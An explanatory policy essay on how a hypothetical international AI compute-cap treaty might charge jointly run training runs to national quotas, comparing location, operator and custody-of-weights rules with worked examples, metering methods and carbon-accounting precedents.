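# Charging shared AI training runs to the states that control the model weights

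## Training caps, national quotas and shared facilities

A training cap limits how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such caps as the core of an international treaty on advanced AI, largely because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge in advance what a model will be able to do. A treaty could also fix a worldwide total for the year, give each state a share of it, and let states train models together in a data centre that few of them could afford alone. The parties would then have to decide whose share to charge when engineers from one state train a model in another with money from several. One answer is the custody rule, which charges the run to whichever state controls the finished model.

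No such treaty exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technical means of enforcement, describes international compute proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation. The proposals also depend on devices, such as meters built into chips, that engineers have not yet developed to the standard a treaty would need. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to agree common limits on development. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he named no figure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026).

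### What training costs and what a copy costs

A present-day AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts their number at hundreds of billions to trillions. Engineers do not set the weights by hand, and at the start of training they are close to random. Chips then feed text through the model, compare its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. They repeat this over trillions of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

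A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Two of the six operations are the multiplication and the addition by which each weight acts on each token, and the other four go on working out the corrections. Take a model with 400 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text:

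6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Running the finished model (inference) takes only the first two operations per weight and token. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, and the training run uses as much computation as thirty billion such answers. Copying the model takes even less computation. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second line in about eleven minutes.

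Developers can also fine-tune finished weights, which means training them further on a smaller body of material to teach the model a specialism or change how it behaves. Fine-tuning can take a small fraction of the first run's compute because it builds on that run's results, although developers now spend much more on such later stages than they once did.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for joint development on the difference between inference and training costs. Inference costs grow with the number of users in each country, while training is one concentrated expense that does not depend on the number of users. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, though they warn that the method behind these figures is weak.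 A developer who wants to stay at the frontier must also pay for repeated runs, experiments and failed attempts.

A state that obtains a copy of the weights gets most of what the training run was funded to produce, regardless of where the chips were or who operated them. If it has enough chips of its own, it can run the model, copy it again and fine-tune it.

### What the published proposals cap

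Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four concentrate on verification and leave the number open. The other four set numerical thresholds: the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Some of these thresholds are outright prohibitions, and others mark the point at which a developer needs a licence or comes under monitoring.

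| Proposal | Prohibits a run above | Licenses or monitors a run above | Prohibits a cluster above | Licenses or monitors a cluster above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

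The loosest prohibition sets its limit a thousand times higher than the strictest. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, and they set their ceiling below models that were already in use. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. They also prohibit post-training (later training on an existing model) that uses more than 10^23 FLOP.

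The cluster limits support the run limits. A draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also sets its cluster threshold at sixteen H100s (an Nvidia chip) or their equivalent. The site's *Article V Chip Consolidation* explains that this size works well with the treaty's FLOP thresholds. An H100 at half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic performs about 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen of them need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. None of these numbers is firm, and the site's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls many of the treaty's quantities guesses that need further study.

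More important for charging, every threshold in the table applies to a single run or a single cluster, and none limits a state's total over a year. Sixty runs of 10^23 FLOP each come to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues set, yet their rules would allow each run if the authorities approved it. An inspector applying this kind of limit also does not need to know whose run it is. A run of 10^28 FLOP, for example, breaks all four sets of rules whichever state ordered it.

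Other papers also propose compute budgets, but for companies rather than states. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) adapts a method from pollution control and would give firms yearly FLOP allowances that they could save or sell. The allowances would cover only inference, on the grounds that a blanket cap on development compute would be harsh, unrealistic and damaging to research. Dean and Larsen's proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) is more relevant here because it would limit the share of a company's compute used to make models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%.

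None of these proposals contains a yearly training quota for each state, so the quota is an assumption, though not a far-fetched one. States that worry about the overall pace of development, and not only about the largest model, would have reason to limit the total compute used in all training runs, and they would be unlikely to sign such a limit without knowing their share. The objection in *AI Cap-and-Trade* to capping total training compute still applies, and the way a treaty charges shared runs does not answer it.

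### Three designs for joint development

Proposals to tie a shared facility to a cap go back at least to 2023. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed one highly secure institution with the sole right to train models above a set amount of compute (10^24 FLOP was suggested), and a moratorium on such training everywhere else. National shares of large-scale training would have no purpose if only one institution could lawfully train at that scale. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* discusses a plan to stop making chips that are capable of training. It includes a related idea, allowing that states might set up internationally governed scientific preserves for such chips.

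Later designs give several states different roles. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a public-private partnership between the United States, the leading companies and allies including Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States led and its allies helped fund. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Belfield considers a network of data centres in several countries but finds it slower, costlier and harder to secure. He thinks the American government would probably make the decisions and notify or consult the others, who could always leave. The partners would begin with a pilot run that trains one frontier model, which they would use through a central service or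 through licensed bodies in their own countries that hold the weights. If the pilot went well, chip makers could sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it, which would restrain training elsewhere without a quota.

Abecassis and colleagues write for a different group, which they call AI bridge powers. These countries have talent, data and some computing capacity, but too little of each to keep up individually with the United States and China. Members would pool resources in a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states, and could network data centres across borders for some of the training. They could contribute money, chips, data or people. The founding members would decide later whether to license the resulting models, run them centrally or release them. The plan is meant to help members catch up by training more, so a cap would have to come from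 outside it.

William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a project modeled on the satellite consortium Intelsat. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions but not major ones, such as releasing model weights. Half of the project's computing capacity would be on American territory and half in other founding countries. One or more companies would develop the models under contract, but the project would own them, with encrypted parts of the weights spread among the founders if engineers can make that work. In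 the plan's summary, members would ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty text would let a member train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and can check that the model will not be able to meaningfully automate AI research.

None of the three designs gives its members yearly allowances of training compute, so none needs a rule for whose allowance a joint run uses up. Such a rule would be much harder to write for some designs than for others. In Belfield's partnership, the United States is both the host and the main decision-maker, so charging the run to the United States would look reasonable on most views, at least until allied bodies received their own weights. Most of the bridge powers would have no core facility on their territory. In MacAskill's project, a company from one country may run the job on chips in another, and the model belongs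 to neither country.

### The accounting problem and a running example

Suppose a treaty sets a global cap on the training compute that all parties together may use in a year and divides it into national quotas, and that the parties also own a shared facility. Every run there counts towards the cap, whoever benefits. If no account were charged for these runs, states could use the facility to get around the treaty. If every participating state were charged in full, the ledger would show several times the compute actually used, and states would have good reason to train alone. The charges for a run should therefore add up to exactly the compute it used.

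A hypothetical example helps compare the ways of charging shared training runs to states. The global cap is 100 units a year, where one unit is 10^24 FLOP. The facility is in Host, one of four member states. The others are B, C and D. Part of the cap is not allocated to any state but held in reserve as a facility account. The facility's runs are charged to this account while no state controls the weights.

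| Account | Units per year |
|---|---|
| Facility account | 30 |
| Host | 35 |
| B | 14 |
| C | 14 |
| D | 7 |
| Global cap | 100 |

During the year, engineers from B travel to the facility and train a model. They first use 6 units on experiments, keeping none of the weights, and then 24 units on the run that produces the model's weights. Only training and the experiments behind it count towards the cap, so inference does not.

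The 24-unit run uses as much compute as the 400-billion-weight model worked out above, and is close to GPT-4, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit a run of this size, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would license it. The full cap of 100 units, or 10^26 FLOP, is tight because it allows only about one run of the size that Belfield, in 2024, treated as the largest yet trained. A real treaty might well allow far more, but multiplying every figure by a hundred would not change the problem.

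The problem is where to enter the 30 units. Host supplied the territory and the electricity, B supplied the engineers, and all four states paid for the building. Any of them might end up with the weights, or none might. Host's quota could cover all 30 units, leaving 5 for everything else Host wants to train that year. The quotas of B, C and D are each too small to cover even the 24-unit run. The facility account could cover all 30 units but would then be empty.

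## Charging by location, by operator or by control of the weights

For each shared run, the treaty body has to record how many operations the run used and which account to charge for them. Meters on the chips can count the operations. Any of three simple rules could determine the account. A location rule charges the state where the chips are. An operator rule charges the state whose engineers or company designed and ran the job. The custody rule charges whichever state controls the resulting weights, or the facility account while no state controls them.

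The location rule fits the way treaties usually work, because a government can inspect and shut down what is on its own territory. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, obliges each party to prevent forbidden AI development within its borders and jurisdiction. The operator rule is also easy to defend, since the operator decides what to train and how much compute to use, but the custody rule is harder to defend.

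### The argument for charging control

The argument runs as follows:

1. The parties divide the cap into national quotas in order to share out AI capability.
2. Once a run is over, the capability it produced lies in the weights, and the chips are free for other work.
3. The charge for a run should therefore go to whoever controls the weights.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a system for sharing out a good should charge whoever obtains it. This assumption seems reasonable, but the two stated premises are more open to doubt.

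The premise that quotas exist to share out capability may not hold. The global cap would work just as well if one agency handed out permits first come, first served, so dividing it by state matters only to parties who care which states get what. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) treat allocation as one of three things governments can do by controlling compute, alongside monitoring AI development and enforcing rules on it. By allocation they mean influence over which AI systems developers build, when, and who builds them. Including who builds them favours the operator rule. A state may want its quota mainly to support an AI industry, with experienced engineers and firms that know how to manage a large job. If that is what quotas share out, B has used part of its share as soon as its engineers finish the run, wherever the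 weights go. The premise therefore holds only if the treaty's parties want quotas for the sake of the models, and the drafters would have to settle that before choosing a rule.

Even for such a treaty, FLOP is a rough measure of what the parties want. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, defends training compute as a filter for picking out models that need closer scrutiny, and warns against treating it as more than that. A filter only has to be roughly accurate near its threshold, but a quota counts every unit of compute equally, even though the value of a unit keeps changing. The article cites research which found that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a unit used at the end of a year achieves about two and a half times as much as one used at the start. All three rules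 have this problem, but it is most awkward for the custody rule, which is based on charging for capability.

The second premise's claim about chips is easy to confirm. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that the chips that trained a frontier model can afterwards run many copies of it, citing an estimate of "millions" by Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic. The same chips could just as well train the next model for someone else.

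The claim about weights is less secure, because a model's capability also depends on how much compute its user devotes to each answer, by letting the model reason at length or make many attempts. On Ord's rule of thumb, ten times the inference compute is worth about as much as five times the training compute. If two states hold the same weights but one can use a hundred times as much compute on each answer, that state is about as well off as if its model had taken 25 times the compute to train, yet the custody rule treats the two states alike. Ansari (2026) goes further in *Beyond Training* and rejects the claim that training compute determines capability at the frontier. He argues that the software around a model, which lets it use tools and keep a memory, can matter as much as the model itself, and that developers can compress abilities into small models that run on consumer hardware.

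Ord considers a scenario in which training runs stay near the size of GPT-4's and developers put the extra compute into deployment. He concludes that weights could become less worth stealing in that case, because a thief would still have to pay for inference, which at scale would be most of the cost. He also considers the opposite case, in which developers use long and expensive reasoning to produce better training material and train the next model on it. The new weights incorporate the results of that reasoning, which makes them more valuable.

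In either case, a state with chips but no weights cannot run the model. The argument therefore needs only the weaker premise that the weights are the part of the capability that the shared run added. The chips existed before the run, and a state can write the surrounding software itself.

The engineers may also learn something from the run, though, and they take that knowledge home whether or not they take the weights. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If B's engineers came back with a discovery of that size, B's 14 units would do the work of about 100. Such discoveries are rare, and nobody could estimate the value of one in FLOP beforehand. The custody rule ignores this gain, while the operator rule at least charges the state whose engineers learned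 from the run.

Charging for use of a model instead of control would be hard to enforce, because a state with its own copy can use it in secret. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Fifteen rest on technology that is already in commercial use, but he rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The treaty body's last chance to charge a state reliably is therefore probably when the state gains control of the model.

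### The example under each rule

Under the location and operator rules, there is always a state to charge, so neither rule needs a facility account. The treaty can therefore divide the example's 30 reserve units among the states in proportion to their existing quotas. This raises Host's quota from 35 to 50 units, B's and C's from 14 to 20 each, and D's from 7 to 10.

| | Location rule | Operator rule | Custody rule |
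|---|---|---|---|
| Facility account | none | none | 30 |
| Quotas of Host, B, C and D | 50, 20, 20, 10 | 50, 20, 20, 10 | 35, 14, 14, 7 |
| Account that pays the 30 units | Host | B | Facility account |
| Outcome | Host has 20 left | B may not train | The account is empty and all quotas are intact |

Under the location rule, B trains its model and Host is charged 30 of its 50 units, although Host may never see the weights. Under the operator rule, the run cannot go ahead, because it needs 30 units and B has only 20. Leaving out the 6 units of experiments would not help, since the final run alone takes 24. A small state joins a shared facility to train models it could not train alone, and the operator rule prevents this. Under the custody rule, the 30 units are charged to the facility account, and no state is charged until the weights leave the facility.

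In effect, though, the states have already contributed units, because the reserve came out of quotas that would otherwise have been larger. Host gave up 15 units, B and C 6 each, and D 3. The four could get the same result under the operator rule if the other three lent B their shares of the 30 units. After the run, Host would have 35 units left, B and C 14 each, and D 7, as under the custody rule.

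The two arrangements give different results only when the weights move. Suppose the facility later hands the weights to Host and keeps no copy. Under the operator rule with loans, the charges stay the same, and Host has obtained a 30-unit model for a charge of 15 units. Under the custody rule, the whole charge passes to Host. Its quota falls from 35 units to 5, and the facility account gets its 30 units back for the members' next run. B could not take the weights on those terms, because it has only 14 units. The custody rule therefore lets a small state train a large model at the facility but not take the weights away.

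### Keeping the total within the cap

The requirement that charges equal the compute used applies to the year as a whole, under all three rules. Let F be the year's charges to the facility account, S the sum of the charges to all the states, and T the training operations that everyone performed, at the facility and at home. The condition is

F + S = T.

The account limits must also add up to the global cap, as they do in the example (30 + 35 + 14 + 14 + 7 = 100). If no account is overdrawn, F + S is at most 100 units, so T is too.

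When the weights pass to Host, F falls by 30 and S rises by 30, so moving the charge leaves their sum unchanged. The same is true if Host takes the weights a year later, provided the treaty body makes both entries in that later year. Host then has 30 fewer units to use and the facility has 30 more, so the parties together can still train with 100 units.

Copies of the weights are harder to account for. Belfield compares a joint project that sends its weights to licensed bodies in member states with a central enrichment plant that ships fuel to nuclear power stations. Uranium is relatively easy to account for because a kilogram in one reactor cannot also be in another or back at the plant. A file sent to Host also remains at the facility unless someone deletes it, and the facility can send it to C as well. If the ledger charged Host and C 30 units each, the members would lose 30 units of permitted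 training. They might want this surcharge to discourage copying, but it would be a penalty rather than a record of compute. To keep the condition, the treaty has to specify how several holders divide one charge.

The custody rule also works only if the facility has an account with units in it. Suppose the states keep the larger quotas of 50, 20, 20 and 10, and under the treaty a facility run uses no state's quota until a state takes the weights. The members could then train with 100 units at home and another 30 at the facility, for a total of 130 under a cap of 100. The facility could even train with 300 units, and every state would still formally be within its quota as long as the weights stayed at the facility and the members used the models remotely.

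Without a reserve taken out of the cap, the custody rule exempts multinational projects from the cap. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis openly proposed such an exemption when they gave their consortium, MAGIC, the sole right to train above the limit. A treaty that adopted the custody rule without a reserve would create the same kind of exemption by accident. With a reserve, the facility has to stop training when it is used up. In the example, C and D would have to wait for their own runs until the next year, or until some state took over the charge for B's model.

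### Models that are dangerous whoever holds them

Who holds the weights hardly matters to people who fear that an advanced AI system could escape human control altogether. Scher and colleagues argue that anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone. They want governments to stop developers before they train a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control inference as well as training. A globally monitored development project appears in their plan only as one of the conditions that might one day justify lifting the restrictions.

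The same fear creates a dilemma for any plan that lets a multinational body train above a limit that binds everyone else. If the limit is so low that a run somewhat above it is certainly safe, states will want to exceed it for their own important projects and will ask why only that body may do so. If the limit is so high that nobody can be sure that a run above it is safe, having several governments supervise the run does not make it safe.

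This objection succeeds against a facility account with no reserve. A funded account is different because it gives the facility no permission that the states lack. A treaty can set a ceiling for any single run, apply it to both the facility and the states, and use the ledger only for runs below it. B's run would be illegal under the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, so there would be nothing to charge.

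That answer depends on the ceiling being in the right place, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. If the parties set the ceiling too high, the size of the largest account matters. In the example, one account can cover a run of at most 50 units under the location and operator rules (Host's quota) and 35 under the custody rule. But a reserve of 60 units would reverse the comparison. It would leave Host 20, B and C 8 each and D 4, and the facility could train a model three times as large as any state could with its own quota. A party worried about loss of control should therefore consider the size of the reserve before the charging rule.

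Other dangers do depend on who has the model. Scher and colleagues list malicious use and extreme concentration of power among the risks of advanced AI, and both depend heavily on whether one government holds the weights or four guard them jointly. Belfield would have inspectors monitor the licensed bodies to stop them from passing the model on or fine-tuning it in ways that give it dangerous abilities. The custody rule does not replace this monitoring, though both require a list of who holds which weights.

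### Counting chips and tracing files

A more practical objection is that inspectors can find chips much more easily than files. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on this difference. Large clusters need a lot of space and power, suppliers can refuse to sell chips to a buyer, and inspectors can measure how much computing the chips do. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and one person's copy takes nothing away from another's. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues likewise find compute easier to control than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset. The location rule requires the treaty body to know where the chips are, while the custody rule requires it to know who has a file that fits on a disk, and it is hard to prove that nobody else has a copy.

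The objection has merit, but the custody rule relies on files only to identify which state to charge. Meters on the chips still determine the size of the charge, so a mistake about copies does limited damage. Suppose C secretly copies B's model. The 30 units stay on the facility account, F + S still equals T, and the cap holds. C has cheated the other members out of their share, but it has not increased the world's total training.

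Hidden chips do more harm because they perform operations that do not appear in any account, which breaks the cap under all three rules. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can detect most data centres down to about 10,000 H100s if the owner does not try to hide them. If the owner actively conceals them, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At about 10^15 operations a second per chip, 10,000 H100s would finish a 24-unit run in 28 days. The location rule is easy to apply only to sites that inspectors know about.

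A shared facility is at least a known site, and its owners have reason to watch one another. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources, because joint institutions tend to give their members enough information to show that nobody is misusing the pool. They think states would need about five years of serious work before they could verify rules about what national data centres compute. This favours shared facilities in general, but it does not show that the members would notice a stolen copy of the weights. If such theft were common, the custody rule would charge honest states and miss those that stole copies. The location rule would then be fairer in practice, even though it may charge a state that has no use of the model.

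### Production and consumption in carbon accounting

Governments have faced a similar choice over carbon dioxide. When a steel mill in one country burns coal to make steel for another, the emissions could be counted against either country. Production-based accounting assigns them to the place where they occur. Consumption-based accounting adds up the emissions along the supply chain and assigns them to the place where people use the goods. Production-based accounting is the usual method under the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement, according to *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024).

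The production method has two versions, which correspond to the location and operator rules. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) distinguishes the territory principle, which the Kyoto Protocol used, from the residence principle, which covers a country's companies and people even when they operate abroad. The custody rule is closer to consumption accounting, because it charges whoever ends up with the product, regardless of where it was produced.

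Carbon accounting is a precedent that weighs against the custody rule. *Tracing two decades of carbon emissions using a network approach* (2023) notes that official accounts still attribute emissions to producers. Researchers have long urged governments to count the carbon in traded goods, which would shift responsibility between producers and users.

Consumption accounting is better established for purchased electricity. *Accounting carbon emissions from electricity generation* (2024) explains that emissions from this electricity, known as Scope 2, usually follow the consumption principle. The accounts still rely on modelling, because nobody can trace power from a particular generator to a particular customer. *Real-Time Carbon Accounting Method for the European Electricity Markets* (2018) therefore proposes estimating the flows through the grid. Tracing weights to a training run would be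 easier, since the treaty body would know which run produced which weights. However, it would have no equivalent of an electricity meter to detect a state's secret copy of a model.

The reasons for charging producers are weaker for compute than for carbon. Burning coal to make steel does damage regardless of where the steel goes, and the mill can often reduce that damage with better equipment. Training operations do no comparable damage, and the treaty counts them because of the model they produce. Host also cannot reduce the number of operations that B's job needs. Consumption accounting works better for carbon than for weights. Buyers use up a tonne of steel only once, so charging producers and charging consumers should give the same world total, but any number of states can hold the same model.

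*Multiscale Orientation Values* describes full producer and full consumer responsibility as two extremes and lists several proposals in between. Gallego and Lenzen suggested in 2005 that producers and consumers share responsibility, and Jakob and colleagues proposed in 2021 to divide it according to economic benefit. A compute treaty could also split the charge, assigning a fifth to the state where the chips are located and the rest to whoever controls the weights. For B's run, it would then charge 6 of the 30 units to Host and the other 24 to the facility account.

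There is a case for charging Host a share, because the chips are on its soil and it could seize them in a crisis, along with any weights stored beside them. But the argument for the custody rule provides no basis for setting that share at a fifth rather than a twentieth, so the members would have to bargain over the figure.

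## How much compute a set of weights carries

The treaty body needs a figure for the whole charge for B's model, whether it assigns Host a fifth of that charge or none. Under the location and operator rules, it needs the figure only once, when the run ends. But under the custody rule, a state may take over the weights years later, so someone has to record the figure alongside the weights and revise it whenever engineers train them further or merge them with others.

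### The ledger, step by step

The first step is to reserve compute before the run. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It already requires much of the paperwork. A party planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it beforehand to the treaty's agency, with all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the party may go ahead, though the agency can extend this deadline. The agency can also monitor the run and ask for copies of the model, including the finished one.

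In the example, B's engineers would file an estimate of 30 units, and the treaty body would reserve 30 units for them in the facility account. If the job took only 27, the other 3 would become available again. If it needed more than 30, B would have to stop because the account would have nothing left.

An estimate of a run's compute is accurate enough for reserving quota but not for charging it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to estimate training compute to within 30%. The EU's AI Act uses the figure to decide which models fall under stricter rules, and an error of that size doesn't change the result for a model far from the threshold. In a quota system, a 30% error on a 24-unit run is 7.2 units, which is more than D may use in a whole year.

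The facility therefore has to meter the chips while they work. A simple method, which the Commission also accepts, multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the fraction of that speed it actually reaches. With 10,000 H100s, 56 days, a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second and a utilisation of 50%, C is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 24 units. Billing records supply the first two numbers and the manufacturer supplies the third, but utilisation is much less certain. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for the first and usually largest stage of training. At 25%, the same 56 days would come to only 12 units.

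Counters on the chips would replace estimates of compute with measurements. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already has FLOP counters, but they are weak evidence against a determined cheat because anyone who controls the chip's firmware can tamper with them. They may be adequate at a facility where four states watch the same machines, but they would not be in a state's own data centre.

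When the run ends, the facility's staff register the weights. They compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies a file, and record it with the FLOP used, the runs that produced the weights and the account charged. They also need to confirm that the file came from the run. Under one proposed technique, proof-of-learning, the developer saves snapshots of the weights and a record of the data during training, so that an inspector can repeat parts of the run and compare the results. The technique needs more research before a treaty could rely on it.

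The last step comes when control changes and the treaty body moves the charge to the new account.

### What the meter should count

AI chips can calculate with 8-, 16- or 32-bit numbers, and work faster with shorter ones. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If the conversion goes by bit length, as in the draft's measure of chip performance, 24 units of 8-bit operations still count as 24, because their 16-bit equivalent is only 12, while 24 units of 32-bit operations count as 48. The European Commission counts every operation once, whatever its bit length, so it would count 24 in both cases. A ledger could use either definition if all parties use the same one.

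The draft treaty defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters (its weights and similar numbers) by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. This covers fine-tuning, large searches for good training settings and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for desirable outputs and penalise it for undesirable ones. B's experiments therefore count as training runs if they adjusted a model's weights, even though B kept none of the results.

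The Commission leaves out more, letting developers exclude failed experiments, tests of the model, the training of auxiliary models that score its answers, and calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. These exemptions make sense for classifying one model, but in a quota system, exempt training would not count toward the parties' cap.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes stricter rules. Its seven principles, too, were written with legal thresholds in mind, so not all of them suit a ledger of quotas.

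| Principle | Use in a quota ledger |
|---|---|
| Count all the compute and money a project spends | Essential, since uncounted training breaks the cap |
| Exclude open resources that others give away | Right for new charges, because a download involves no training |
| Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society | Breaks the cap unless such work has its own reserve |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Suitable for reservations and very small runs |
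| Require itemised reports that auditors can check | Essential |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Little use, though invoices can expose a false compute figure |
| Update thresholds and standards regularly | Useful between accounting years, disruptive within one |

Casper and colleagues argue for counting everything because developers will otherwise move compute into whatever the rules exempt. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs had improved V3. They admit that developers can exploit the exemption for safety work in the same way, by passing off ordinary improvements as safety measures, and they would require a justification that auditors can check.

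### Experiments and failed runs

In the earlier example, all 30 units moved with B's model when Host took it. Taken literally, the custody rule moves only 24, because nobody will ever control weights from the 6 units of experiments, and those units have to stay on the facility account. Host is left with 11 units, and the facility gets back 24 of its 30.

Casper and colleagues would count the 6 units as part of the model's development. The Commission would not, because the experiments improved the model only through what people learned from them. A ledger can charge someone for the experiments, as Casper and colleagues would require, without counting them as part of the weights, which the Commission would exclude them from. One experiment may also inform several later models, and any division of its compute among them would be arbitrary.

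B could exploit this by calling the first 10 units of its main run an experiment and continuing from the resulting weights. Checking the weights each run starts from prevents this. A run that starts from random numbers inherits no compute, but if the main run starts from the weights of an "experiment", the experiment's 10 units count toward the model.

The larger difficulty is that experiments and other research appear to take far more compute in practice than the fifth that experiments take in the example. Denain and Wu, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. At the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, which published their spending when they went public, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the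 companies never released. A 24-unit run would need 82 further units at MiniMax's ratio and 226 at OpenAI's, the latter more than twice the global cap.

These are shares of spending, and research gets fewer operations per dollar because chips stand idle between experiments. If research got half as many operations per dollar, the further compute would still be 41 units at MiniMax's ratio and 113 at OpenAI's. The sample is three companies, and the margins of error are wide. A facility run by latecomers might need fewer experiments because its engineers could learn from the leaders, although Z.ai's low share does not fit that idea.

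Even so, the custody rule may settle who is charged for only a minority of the compute used in development. The rest would accumulate on the facility account. If compute were divided the way spending is, a reserve of 30 units might support a final run of only 3 to 7 units. The members could instead add the compute used in the year's experiments to the charges for the finished models, in proportion to the models' size. In the example, this would add a quarter of a unit to each of Host's 24 units and bring its charge back to 30. Host would then be charged for failed experiments from which B's engineers learned. If all members see the results, it seems fairer to charge experiments to the facility account and set a yearly limit on them.

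### Fine-tuned and merged models

Suppose B's engineers fine-tune the 24-unit model the following year, using 1 unit. The new model carries 25 units, because all that compute went into its weights, but only 1 unit is a new charge. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the same method to compare small models that share their pre-training, the first stage of training, by subtracting that stage's compute from the total.

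A later transfer moves only the compute that the recipient hasn't already been charged for. If Host takes the fine-tuned model and nobody else keeps a copy of it or its base, 25 units move to Host. If Host took over the base model earlier, only 1 more unit moves. Counting the full carried figure both times would charge Host 49 units for weights that took 25 to train.

The EU's rules for modified models would not work here. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then it documents only the modification. For the 24-unit model, that threshold is 8 units. The exemption spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but a state that had it could make ten fine-tuned versions at 7 units each and report none of the 70 units.

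The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It takes the opposite approach. Like the agreement by Scher and colleagues, it limits later training to a tenth of a unit per run, so even B's 1-unit job would be illegal. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows why a treaty might be so strict. Thomson Reuters improved Qwen3.5-397B, a model whose weights anyone can download, with a final run that took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The team had at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips, which could have performed at most about 1.5 units in that time, even at their full 16-bit speed. On the company's own set of tests, which leans towards legal work, the average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, compared with 79.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Development cost about $40 million in total, mostly for reusable research and engineering.

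A charge of 1.5 units understates the compute behind such a developer's final model. But the treaty should follow Casper and colleagues and not charge the developer for Qwen's original training, since anyone can get that model free. They would make an exception for a developer that releases a half-finished model and then builds on it within about six months. They also treat organisations in a formal partnership as one developer. Without that provision, Host could publish a base model and B could finish it using little of its own quota. The global total would still be right, because the charge for the base model would remain in the ledger, but B would have a model that took more compute than was charged to its quota.

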